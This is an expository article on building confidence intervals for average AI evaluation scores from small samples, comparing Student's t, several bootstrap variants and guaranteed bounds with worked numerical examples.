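# Confidence intervals for average AI evaluation scores from small samples: Student's t and the bootstrap

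## From a list of scores to a confidence interval

An AI evaluation usually runs a system on a limited number of tasks, scores each result and reports the average. Other tasks of the same kind, or a second try at the same ones, would have given a somewhat different average. A confidence interval is a range, normally around the average, that indicates how far the average may be from the true value because of this chance variation. A typical result is "82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 90%".

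Two methods of computing such intervals are widely used. The older one is a formula with a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which William Gosset published in 1908 under the pen name "Student". The other is the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. In place of the formula, a program draws thousands of new samples from the existing scores and records how much their averages vary.

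Sources disagree on whether to use Student's t or the bootstrap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the bootstrap as unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends it as the default for most comparisons between learning algorithms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against using it with fewer than 100 items.

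With thousands of independent scores, the dispute hardly matters, because the intervals are nearly the same. But many evaluations are much smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, mention a mathematics benchmark of 15 competition problems and a machine-learning benchmark of 75 contests. Evaluations are often small in large part because they are expensive to make. Lawyers and law students labelled the 510 contracts in one legal dataset, at an estimated cost of about $2 million.

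### What the average estimates

The average of 50 scores describes those 50 scores exactly. Uncertainty arises when an evaluator uses that average to estimate something else, called the target quantity. An evaluator can use the same scores to estimate several different targets.

Often the target is a system's mean score over all tasks of a kind. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions, and aims to estimate the system's average over that population. Repeating the evaluation then means drawing new questions, so chance in which questions are drawn counts as error even if the system never varies its answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If A has an even chance of being right on a randomly drawn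 question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so B's two-question lead could easily be due to chance.

An evaluator may instead want the expected score on one fixed set of tasks. A repeat would use exactly the same tasks, so scores would vary only because language models choose their words partly at random and can solve a problem on one try but fail it on the next. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers this the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or auditing a fixed bank of questions. Wang would allow it in far fewer cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public, arguing that most evaluations exist to measure an ability that extends beyond their own questions. Wang's view fits how most people read a benchmark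 score, but Ye's target suits a developer who runs the same 40 checks on every new version of a product and cares about those 40 in particular.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, uses "generalized accuracy" for the mean over all similar questions and "benchmark accuracy" for the score on the fixed set. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

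The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of N tasks. Write b for the variance between tasks in its expected score, and w for the average variance between attempts at a single task. The variance of the average is

(b + w) / N for the mean over all tasks, and w / N for the fixed set.

Ye describes an extreme case, a system that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, so b = 1/4 and w = 0. With 100 such tasks, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 as an estimate for the whole population of tasks, but zero as an estimate for the fixed set, because every repeat gives exactly 50%. With one attempt per task, we can estimate only the sum b + w, so the ordinary interval suits the mean over all tasks but, as NIST notes, is too wide for the fixed set.

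A model's attempts at the same problem form a cluster, a group of scores that tend to move together. To measure the effect of ignoring clusters, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, used results from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. They first pooled each model's 495 pass/fail results as though they were unrelated. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for the model's average score on new problems, and about twice the correct width for its average score on those 99.

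When a study evaluates a learning algorithm, a third possible target is the mean score over training runs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce programs that behave very differently. Patterson and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent produced by one run from the algorithm that can produce many agents, and compare them to a single rat and its subspecies. The sample size for the mean over training runs is the number of runs. Testing one trained agent on a thousand episodes gives a precise estimate of that agent's performance, but the extra episodes don't reduce the uncertainty about how the next run will perform.

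The distinction also matters for language models. *CodeLift* (2026), which presents a way of training coding models, trained one model with each of its main methods and computed confidence intervals by resampling only the software issues in the test set. According to its appendix, these intervals measure variation across issues for those particular trained models. They do not account for how much a second training run could shift the results.

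### Standard error, independence and skewness

Call the scores x₁, …, xₙ and their average x̄. The sample standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and the standard error of the average is

SE = s / √n.

The standard error is an estimate of the standard deviation of x̄ across repeated evaluations, each with a new sample of the same size. Because its formula divides by the square root of the number of scores, halving it takes four times as many scores.

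Dividing by √n is correct only if the scores are independent, meaning that knowing whether one score is above or below the true mean doesn't help predict the others. Scores on ten questions about the same passage are usually not independent, because a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss several of them.

A distribution is skewed when it has a longer tail on one side. The usual measure of skewness is the average of ((x − μ)/σ)³, where μ is the true mean and σ the true standard deviation. It is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. Scores from training runs can be badly skewed. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a small driving task called Mountain Car. Most agents ended with scores near −450 and a minority near −250. The mean was about −425, which describes neither group well.

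### What the 95% refers to

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value of the quantity being estimated. The confidence level is the coverage the method is designed to have. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value. In a simulation, for example, a researcher can generate 1,000 artificial samples from a known distribution and compute a 95% interval from each. If 925 of the intervals contain the true mean, the coverage is 92.5%, which is below the intended 95%.

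An evaluator with real data has one sample and one interval, which either contains the target or misses it. The 95% describes how often intervals from very many studies would contain their targets, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that all the assumptions behind the intervals must be correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the common misreading to confusing what can be said before and after seeing the data. Before the data are collected, the procedure has a 95% chance of producing an interval that contains the true value, but once the interval has been computed, the theory gives no probability that it does. To get that probability, an analyst needs a Bayesian credible interval, which requires a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each possible value was beforehand. Researchers make this mistake too. The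 review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* cites a 1999 study that presented a version of the misreading as the correct interpretation.

A 95% interval has only about an 83% chance of containing the average from a repeat of the evaluation, as *On variation and uncertainty* reports from work by Cumming and colleagues. The second average has its own error, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 1.39 standard deviations of that difference, and a normal distribution has 83% of its mass within 1.39 standard deviations of the centre.

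A narrow interval can also be due to luck. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was wider with 20 training runs than with 3. On each task, the first three scores happened to be close together, and no one could have told from them alone that the next 17 would widen the spread.

### The normal interval and the t interval

The normal interval is

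x̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

The normal-based 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the shape of the scores' distribution. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The theorem applies to large samples, so it does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate for ten scores.

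The t interval keeps the same centre and the same standard error and changes only the multiplier:

x̄ ± t × SE,

where t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval it is 4.303 with 3 scores, 2.262 with 10 and 1.962 with 1,000. The larger multiplier makes up for the fact that s is itself an estimate, and a rough one when n is small. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the t interval has exactly 95% coverage at any sample size from two upwards.

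The t interval relies heavily on the assumption that the scores come from a normal distribution. Patterson and colleagues advise plotting the scores first to see whether the assumption is believable, but they point out that this is hard with a tiny sample, because two scores are far too few to judge it even though they are enough to compute the interval.

### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap makes no assumption of normality. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and imitates the act of sampling:

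1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement, so that some scores turn up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the average of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

This is the simplest bootstrap interval and the one most people mean by "the bootstrap". It still requires independent scores and a sample that resembles the population.

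### Ten episode scores

Suppose an agent plays ten episodes in an environment, each from a new random start, and scores 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The goal is to estimate the agent's mean score over all episodes the environment could generate.

The scores add up to 8.0, so the average is 0.80. The squared distances from the average add up to 0.48, with 0.36 coming from the single score of 0.2. Dividing 0.48 by 9 gives 0.0533, and the square root of that is 0.231. Dividing 0.231 by √10 gives a standard error of 0.073.

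For the bootstrap, one resample might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, with an average of 0.74. The low score, 0.2, appears twice. In about 35% of resamples it does not appear, and their averages centre on 0.87. In about 7% it appears three or more times, and the lower end of the interval comes from these resamples.

| Interval | Calculation | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
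| Normal | 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.073 | 0.657 | 0.943 | 0.286 |
| t | 0.80 ± 2.262 × 0.073 | 0.635 | 0.965 | 0.330 |
| Percentile bootstrap | middle 95% of resampled averages | about 0.65 | about 0.91 | about 0.26 |

The t interval is about a quarter wider than the bootstrap interval, and the bootstrap interval extends further below the mean than above it because the scores are skewed towards low values. Whether these differences matter depends on the decision. If a rule required the whole interval to lie above 0.65, the agent would pass with the normal interval, fail with the t interval and be borderline with the bootstrap interval, whose lower end is at 0.65. With a threshold of 0.60 the agent would pass whichever interval was used, and with 0.70 it would fail.

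The one bad episode affects the interval more than the choice of method does. Without it, the other nine scores average 0.867, with a t interval of 0.790 to 0.944. Including it lowers the bottom end by about 0.155, while switching from normal to t lowers it by 0.022. An evaluator could easily have missed this failure, because if one episode in ten goes this badly in the long run, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of including none. An interval computed only from the other scores would not allow for such a failure.

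A confidence interval is a range for the average score, so individual episodes can score well outside it. Three of the ten scores here (0.2 and both 1.0s) lie outside even the widest of the intervals.

### Why more resamples do not add data

Drawing more bootstrap resamples does not make a small sample less of a problem. There are ten billion ordered ways to draw ten scores from ten with replacement, or 92,378 if the order does not matter. A program could go through all of them and compute the exact bootstrap interval, with no randomness from resampling, but that interval would still be based on only ten episodes, one of them bad.

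Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, separates the variation due to the original sample from the variation due to random resampling. He drew several samples of nine from one population and bootstrapped each, and the bootstrap distributions differed substantially in spread and shape. When he bootstrapped a single sample repeatedly, the distributions barely changed, and raising the number of resamples from 1,000 to 10,000 removed most of the remaining variation. He considers 1,000 resamples adequate for rough work but advises 10,000 or more when accuracy matters, because the ends of the interval depend on the tails of the distribution, where few resamples fall.

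*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50,000 resamples for its main intervals, but the number of training seeds, 50, limits their precision.

### Pass/fail, fractional and rubric scores

The methods above can be applied to any kind of score, but their accuracy in small samples depends on how the scores are distributed. Arawjo notes that the scores common in AI evaluation rarely follow a normal distribution, and they come in three main types.

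A pass/fail score is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The variance of these scores follows from the pass rate p, so the standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n). When every item passes, the standard error is zero, and the normal and t intervals shrink to a single point. The percentile bootstrap interval does too, because every resample consists of ones. But ten passes out of ten do not prove that the pass rate is 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula made for pass rates, does not shrink to a point. For 50 passes out of 50, it runs from 92.9% to 100%.

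Fractional scores can take any value between two limits, usually 0 and 1. Examples are the share of a program's tests that pass and the F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. The pass/fail formula is wrong for these scores and tends to make the intervals too wide. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had used it for F1 scores. For the ten episode scores, the formula would give a standard error of 0.126 instead of 0.073.

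A human or machine grader produces rubric scores by checking an answer against a list of criteria or picking a grade on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. The scores can take only certain values, and they often cluster at one end of the scale. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on the teaching of second languages, gives each criterion a weight, adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, and divides by the total of the positive weights. Some criteria carry penalties, so an answer that earns 3 and 2 points out of a possible 6 and incurs a penalty of 2 would score (3 + 2 − 2)/6 = 0.5. If the result is negative, the benchmark reports 0, so bad and very bad answers can receive the same score. Its intervals account for the sampling of tasks but not for uncertainty about the judge and the criteria. If a judge is consistently too generous, adding tasks will narrow the interval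 but won't correct the average.

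## What theory says about t and bootstrap intervals

For the ten episode scores, the t interval was 0.33 wide and the percentile bootstrap interval was about 0.26 wide. Most of that difference in width would appear with almost any ten scores, because the percentile method leaves out two adjustments that the t interval makes.

### Why the t interval is exact for normal scores

The t statistic is the distance between the sample average and the true mean, measured in standard errors:

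t = (x̄ − μ) / SE.

With ten scores, the interval x̄ ± 2.262 × SE contains μ whenever t lies between −2.262 and 2.262, so its coverage depends only on the distribution of t.

When the scores are independent and normal, x̄ − μ is normal with standard deviation σ/√n, and (n − 1)s²/σ² has the same distribution as a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables. The sample mean x̄ and standard deviation s are also independent, so a sample with an unusually high average is no more likely than any other to have a small spread. Dividing x̄ − μ by s/√n cancels σ, so the ratio's distribution depends only on n. A table of that distribution gives the multiplier for each n that produces exactly 95% coverage. At n = 5 the multiplier is 2.776, and using 1.96 instead would lower coverage to about 88%.

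### Why the percentile bootstrap is too narrow

The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population, so the variance of the scores it draws has n in the denominator, rather than the n − 1 in s². The resampled averages therefore have a standard deviation of √[(n − 1)/n] × SE, which is slightly too small. The observed scores lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, and resampling loses the correction that s² makes for this by dividing by n − 1.

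The percentile method also has no t multiplier. If the resampled averages form a roughly normal bell, their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles lie 1.96 of their standard deviations from the centre, however few scores there are. Compared with the t interval, the width of the percentile interval is about

√[(n − 1)/n] × 1.96 / t.

| Scores | Effect of dividing by n | Effect of using 1.96 | Width relative to t | Coverage for normal scores |
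|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.97 | 94% |

These figures slightly overstate the percentile interval's coverage, because the interval also responds to the sample's skewness, which is pure noise when scores are normally distributed. Hesterberg calls it backward that people tend to think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

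The t interval is exact when scores are normal. Hesterberg calls this exactness a bit of a distraction, since real populations are never exactly normal. But the interval's larger multiplier also helps when scores aren't normal, because s is still uncertain. In his simulations with exponential data, which have a long upper tail, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile interval for samples of up to 34 observations.

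A simple way to widen the percentile bootstrap interval is to use more extreme percentiles. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles at n = 10, and the 0.10th and 99.90th at n = 5, which reproduces the t interval's width when the resampled averages are normal. For exponential data, it performed better than the t interval with seven or more observations. Drawing n − 1 scores in each resample instead of n is even simpler, but it corrects only the variance denominator and leaves the multiplier at 1.96.

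The denominator problem can be severe in a benchmark with many small categories. If an evaluator resamples separately within each category, the shortfall depends on how many tasks there are per category, not in total. Hesterberg found this problem in a British government survey with two people in every stratum, where the bootstrap standard error was √½ times what it should have been, or about 29% too small. A benchmark with 100 categories of two tasks each would have the same problem despite its 200 tasks.

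### How skewness distorts the t statistic

With skewed scores, x̄ and s are no longer independent. Suppose most scores are high and a few are very low. A sample with too few low scores has an average that is too high and a standard deviation that is too small, so its interval is centered too high and is too short to reach the true mean. A sample with too many low scores has an average that is too low, but its large standard deviation usually makes the interval long enough to include the true mean. Most intervals that miss the true mean are therefore too high.

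An Edgeworth expansion puts numbers on this. It starts from the normal approximation and adds correction terms in powers of 1/√n. For the t statistic, the expansion up to the first correction is

P(t ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + [γ / (6√n)] × (2x² + 1) × φ(x),

where γ is the skewness of the scores, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. Φ(x) alone is the central limit theorem. The factor γ/(6√n) sets the size of the correction, which is zero for symmetric scores and halves when the number of scores quadruples. The factor 2x² + 1 makes the correction matter more in the tails, where the ends of a confidence interval lie. The terms left out are of order 1/n, meaning that they shrink in proportion to 1/n.

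If the scores have skewness γ, their average x̄ has skewness γ/√n. The t statistic has skewness of about −2γ/√n, twice as large and in the opposite direction, because extreme scores affect its denominator more than its numerator.

At x = 1.96, (2x² + 1)φ(x)/6 is about 0.085. In large samples, a nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true mean on one side with probability 2.5% plus 8.5% × |γ|/√n, and on the other with probability 2.5% minus the same amount. With a skewness of −1 and 100 scores, the interval lies entirely above the true mean about 3.3% of the time and entirely below it about 1.7% of the time.

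### Why the errors on the two sides partly cancel

The two miss rates in that example still add up to 5% because (2x² + 1)φ(x) has the same value at −1.96 as at 1.96, so the increase in misses on one side equals the decrease on the other. The error in total coverage therefore comes from the later terms of the expansion and is of order 1/n, while the error on each side is of order 1/√n. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026), which develops a bootstrap that needs little computation, uses a similar but more elaborate cancellation to reduce the two-sided error to order 1/n².

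The number of scores a t interval needs depends heavily on whether the accuracy requirement applies to the miss rate on each side or to total coverage. For exponential data, which have a skewness of 2, Hesterberg's simulations showed that 4,815 observations are needed to keep each side's miss rate between 2.25% and 2.75%. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) quotes a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver that n should be at least (5.66γ)², where γ is the skewness, for a nominal 95% t interval to have at least 94% total coverage. For exponential data, that is 128 observations.

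Hesterberg rejects the total as a standard because nearly every finding has a direction, and an error at one end doesn't make up for an error at the other. His objection matters most when a decision depends on one end of the interval. Suppose a developer will deploy an agent only if the lower end is above some threshold. If the agent usually succeeds but occasionally fails badly, the lower end will be too high. Relying on the cancellation is easier to justify when an evaluator only wants to indicate the uncertainty around a reported average.

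### A third of the correction

Solving the expansion for μ gives an interval that allows for skewness. In large samples its ends are

x̄ + SE × { [γ / (6√n)] × (2z² + 1) ± z }, with z = 1.96.

The percentile bootstrap, apart from its narrowness, has its ends at

x̄ + SE × { [γ / (6√n)] × (z² − 1) ± z }.

The percentile interval shifts towards the longer tail, but not far enough, and the t interval does not shift at all. The percentile interval makes a fraction (z² − 1)/(2z² + 1) of the needed shift. This is about 27% for a 90% interval, 33% for a 95% interval and 39% for a 99% interval. The correction is partial because the resampled averages reflect the skewness of x̄ but not the way the standard error changes with x̄.

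Hesterberg argues that an interval has to guard against the sample containing fewer scores from the long tail than it should. Many people have the opposite intuition. After seeing one terrible score among ten, they may think that bad luck lowered the average and that the true average is probably higher.

The ten episode scores have a skewness of about −1.88, so γ/(6√n) is −0.099. The full first-order correction shifts the interval down by 0.099 × 8.68 = 0.86 standard errors, or about 0.063. The corrected interval is about 0.59 to 0.88 with 1.96 as the multiplier, and about 0.55 to 0.88 with Student's 2.262 in place of z throughout, as in Hesterberg's version of the formula. The ordinary t interval was 0.635 to 0.965, and the percentile interval was about 0.65 to 0.91. If the lower limit had to be above 0.60, the agent would pass with either uncorrected interval and fail with either corrected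 one.

Nearly all of this correction comes from the score of 0.2, because the other nine scores have a skewness of only −0.09.

### The bootstrap-t interval

The bootstrap-t interval estimates the distribution of the t statistic from the data instead of taking it from Student's table:

1. Compute x̄ and SE from the original scores.
2. Draw a resample of n scores with replacement, and compute its average x̄\* and its own standard error SE\*.
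3. Compute t\* = (x̄\* − x̄) / SE\*. The original average plays the part of the true mean, since it is the true mean of the population from which the resample came.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t\*, written q₁ and q₂.
5. The interval runs from x̄ − q₂ × SE to x̄ − q₁ × SE.

The percentiles swap places in the last step because a large positive t means the average is too high, so the interval needs to extend further down. The method corrects for skewness without an explicit formula. Hall's *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* describes the resampling as an implicit estimate of the first term in the Edgeworth expansion.

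In the ten-episode example, the 35% of resamples that leave out the score of 0.2 have averages around 0.87 and standard errors of about 0.03, so their t\* is typically a little above 2. Roughly one resample in six has a t\* above 2.262, compared with one in forty under Student's t distribution. The lower end of the bootstrap-t interval is therefore well below that of the ordinary t interval.

The same mechanism can make the interval far too long. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, warn that the method can be numerically unstable, especially when it resamples the data directly without assuming a distribution. If all n draws pick the same score, SE\* is zero and t\* is infinite. When all n scores are different, this has probability n^(1 − n), which is negligible at n = 10. But tied scores make it far more likely, and Owen found infinitely long intervals with as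 many as 19 observations when the data were small counts.

Pass/fail scores are the worst case. If nine of ten items pass, about 35% of resamples contain only passes. Each of these resamples has a standard error of zero and an average above 0.9, so t\* is infinite. Because this happens in more than 2.5% of resamples, q₂ is also infinite and the interval has no lower end. The interval also has no lower end for any set of ten or more items with one, two or three failures.

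### The BCa interval

BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". Efron published the method in 1987. It keeps the resampled averages of the percentile bootstrap and changes which percentiles become the ends of the interval:

1. Draw the resamples and compute their averages, as for the percentile interval.
2. Find the share of those averages that lie below x̄, counting ties as half, and convert it to a normal quantile z₀. If the share is exactly half, z₀ is zero.
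3. Compute the acceleration a, which measures how fast the standard error changes as the mean changes. For an average, it is the skewness of the sample divided by 6√n.
4. In place of the 2.5th percentile, use the one at Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / [1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)] ). For the upper end, replace −1.96 with +1.96.

For the ten episode scores, a and z₀ are both about −0.10. The formula replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 0.4th and the 93rd, which gives an interval of about 0.58 to 0.89. This is close to the 0.59 to 0.88 from the Edgeworth correction with 1.96, as expected, because both correct for the same skewness.

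BCa corrects the position of the interval but not its narrowness in small samples. Like the percentile interval, it gets its width from resampled averages that vary too little, and it has no counterpart to the t multiplier.

### Why better rates need not help with ten scores

A method is first-order accurate if its coverage error on each side shrinks like 1/√n, and second-order accurate if it shrinks like 1/n. The t interval and the percentile bootstrap are first-order accurate. Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, examined seven bootstrap methods and identified bootstrap-t and BCa, which are both second-order accurate, as the most promising. According to DiCiccio and Efron, poor numerical results had discouraged use of the bootstrap-t until Hall's analysis revived interest in it.

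All these methods have total coverage errors of order 1/n, so the comparison depends on the constants multiplying 1/n. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives Hall's formulas for several intervals, and *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall* (2025) adds the entry for t missing from Hall's table. The leading error in the coverage of a 95% interval is 0.117/n times the expression below, where k is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a normal distribution.

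| Interval | Error on one side | Expression for total coverage | Predicted coverage, exponential data, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | order 1/√n | 0.14k − 2.12γ² | 93.2% |
| Percentile bootstrap | order 1/√n | −0.72k − 0.37γ² − 3.35 | 92.9% |
| Bootstrap-t | order 1/n | −2.84k + 4.25γ² | 95.0% |

The constant −3.35 in the percentile row reflects the narrowness described earlier, which remains even when the scores are normal. Skewness harms the percentile method less than it harms t, but the constant applies whatever the distribution. For exponential data at n = 50, the two methods perform almost equally well.

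The perfect figure for the bootstrap-t is partly due to the choice of test case. Exponential data have a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, and with those values the two terms in the bootstrap-t's row cancel almost exactly. Hesterberg's simulations of skewed data also use the exponential distribution, so they show the method at its best. For data with the same skewness and heavier tails, the method's error would be negative.

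These formulas are not enough to show which method is best for ten scores, because a rate describes how quickly an error shrinks as n grows, not how large the error is at a given n. For example, an error of 3/n is larger than an error of 0.5/√n for every n below 36. The approximation itself can also fail at n = 10. Putting the skewness and excess kurtosis (about 2.8) of the ten episode scores into the bootstrap-t row gives an impossible predicted coverage of 103%.

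Second-order methods also have to estimate skewness from the sample, which is hardest when the sample is small. The sample skewness of ten scores always lies between −2.67 and 2.67, and it reaches those limits when nine scores are identical and one differs. But if a system passes 99% of the time, its pass/fail scores have a true skewness of about −9.8. No resampling scheme can recover that value from ten results when nine or ten of them are passes.

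Owen notes that the theory behind the rates also assumes the data are not confined to evenly spaced values, as counts are. Many evaluation scores violate this assumption, including pass/fail scores and whole-number grades from 1 to 5.

The remaining evidence is numerical. Owen compared intervals for samples of 2 to 20. The bootstrap-t came much closer to 95% coverage than BCa, but its intervals were long and varied greatly in length. BCa intervals were shorter but often contained the true mean far less than 95% of the time. Owen's own variant gives each score a random positive weight, so that no score ever drops out of a resample. Its intervals were shorter than those of the ordinary bootstrap-t and covered better than BCa, and they stay finite unless all the scores are equal. He also points out that there is no agreed way to weigh width against coverage, so the choice is partly a matter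 of judgement. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which used measured performance scores, found that the t interval had better coverage than the percentile and BCa intervals with ten cases.

### Identical scores

When all the scores are equal, the BCa interval shrinks to a single point, as the t and percentile intervals do. In the bootstrap-t, each t\* is then zero divided by zero, and the usual convention for handling this also reduces the interval to a single point.

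A good system often passes every item, and the t and bootstrap intervals are then the single value 100%. A system with a true pass rate of 95% has a 60% chance of passing every item in a ten-item evaluation. When it does, the interval misses the true rate, so coverage can't exceed about 40%. More items don't help if failures are proportionally rarer. With 50 items and a true pass rate of 99%, the chance of a perfect score is again about 60%. Romano and Wolf (2000) show more generally, in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, that for any sample size, a low enough failure rate brings the coverage of normal and bootstrap intervals as close to zero as one likes.

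Pass/fail scores have a direct remedy, because the pass rate determines the whole distribution. A system with a true pass rate of 74% passes ten out of ten items about 5% of the time, so a perfect score on ten items is weak evidence against a rate of 75% or 80%. The Wilson interval accounts for this, and a bootstrap can too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the percentile bootstrap erratic at high pass rates and fixed it by adding one invented pass and one invented failure to the data.

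The remedy is less obvious for fractional scores. Ten scores of exactly 1.0 give little information about how bad a rare failure would be, but the interval's zero width is at least a warning sign. Ten scores between 0.97 and 1.00 give a narrow interval that has the same weakness but looks like an ordinary result.

### Why no method works for every distribution

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for the mean can guarantee 95% coverage without some limit on the possible distributions of the scores.

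Their theorem applies to a family of distributions if each has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a method's confidence set contains the true mean with probability at least 95% for every member, the set must be so large that, for every member, it also contains any other given number with probability at least 95%. If a method always gives a finite interval for even one member, its worst-case coverage over the family is zero.

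The proof uses rare extreme values. Suppose an AI agent costs $2 to run on nearly every task, but on one task in a million it gets stuck in a loop and costs $1 billion. Its mean cost is about $1,002. A sample of 100 tasks has a 99.99% chance of containing only $2 runs, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from an agent that always costs $2. A method with guaranteed coverage would therefore have to include $1,002 in its interval for both agents. Since the rare cost could have been any other amount, the interval would have to include every other possible mean too. Changing the rule for when to stop collecting data does not help, because the theorem also covers sample sizes that depend on the results so far.

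This is a worst-case statement. For any one distribution with a finite variance, the coverage of the t interval still approaches 95% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution and may not be clear from the sample. Every practical interval for costs, times or other unbounded quantities therefore assumes that extreme values are not both too rare and too large.

### Guaranteed bounds for scores with a known range

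The theorem doesn't apply to scores between 0 and 1, because a rare failure can lower their mean by only a limited amount. The t and bootstrap intervals still have no coverage guarantee for such scores, as the example of identical scores shows, but other methods do.

The oldest of them in common use is Hoeffding's inequality. For independent scores between 0 and 1, it gives a 95% interval of

x̄ ± √[ ln(40) / (2n) ].

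It uses only the range and ignores how much the scores vary. An empirical Bernstein bound takes the sample variance into account. In the version in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009), applied separately to each end, the interval is

x̄ ± { √[ 2s² ln(80) / n ] + 7 ln(80) / [3(n − 1)] }.

The first term resembles an ordinary standard error with a larger multiplier. The second protects against a sample variance that is too small by chance, and it stays positive even when all the scores are identical. In small samples, the second term makes up most of the width. The half-widths below are for scores with a standard deviation of 0.231, the same as that of the ten episodes.

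| Scores | t | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.429 | 1.352 |
| 50 | 0.066 | 0.192 | 0.305 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.032 |

With ten scores, the empirical Bernstein interval is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so it is uninformative. It becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only above 200 scores, and with 1,000 scores it is still more than twice as wide as the t interval.

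Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route. For each candidate value m of the true mean, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the scores one by one. After n scores the gambler's capital is

(1 + λ₁(x₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(x₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − m)),

where each stake λᵢ depends only on earlier scores and is small enough to keep the capital from going negative. If m is the true mean, every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at $1. The probability that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. So if the capital does reach $20, the evaluator can rule out m, and the values that survive form the 95% confidence set. In the version called the hedged capital process, the gambler splits the money between bets that the mean is above m and bets that it is below. Li, Li and Dai (2023), in *Li, Li, and Dai's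 Contribution to the Discussion*, note its connection to a theory that founds probability on games.

This method gives an interval with nonzero width even when all ten scores are perfect. A gambler who bets the maximum that the mean is above m multiplies the capital by 1/m with each score of 1. For m = 0.74, ten such scores turn $1 into about $20, so the method rules out means below about 0.74, in agreement with the pass-rate calculation above. If half the money has to go on the opposite bet, the lower limit drops to about 0.69. In practice the gambler has to make smaller bets, because a single score of 0 would lose all the money staked at the maximum, and smaller bets make the interval wider.

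All methods with this guarantee give wider intervals than the normal interval, which is based on the central limit theorem. Owen describes them as much wider, although newer methods improve on older ones. Romano and Wolf calculate the difference for an earlier method by Anderson, which finds every distribution compatible with the observed scores and collects their means. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Anderson's interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the normal interval in large samples, so matching the normal interval's width would take nearly six times as many scores. Romano and Wolf also prove that no guaranteed interval can be narrower than the normal interval in the limit, and they construct one that matches its width there. The extra width can therefore vanish with enough data, but an evaluator with 20 tasks will still get a wider interval.

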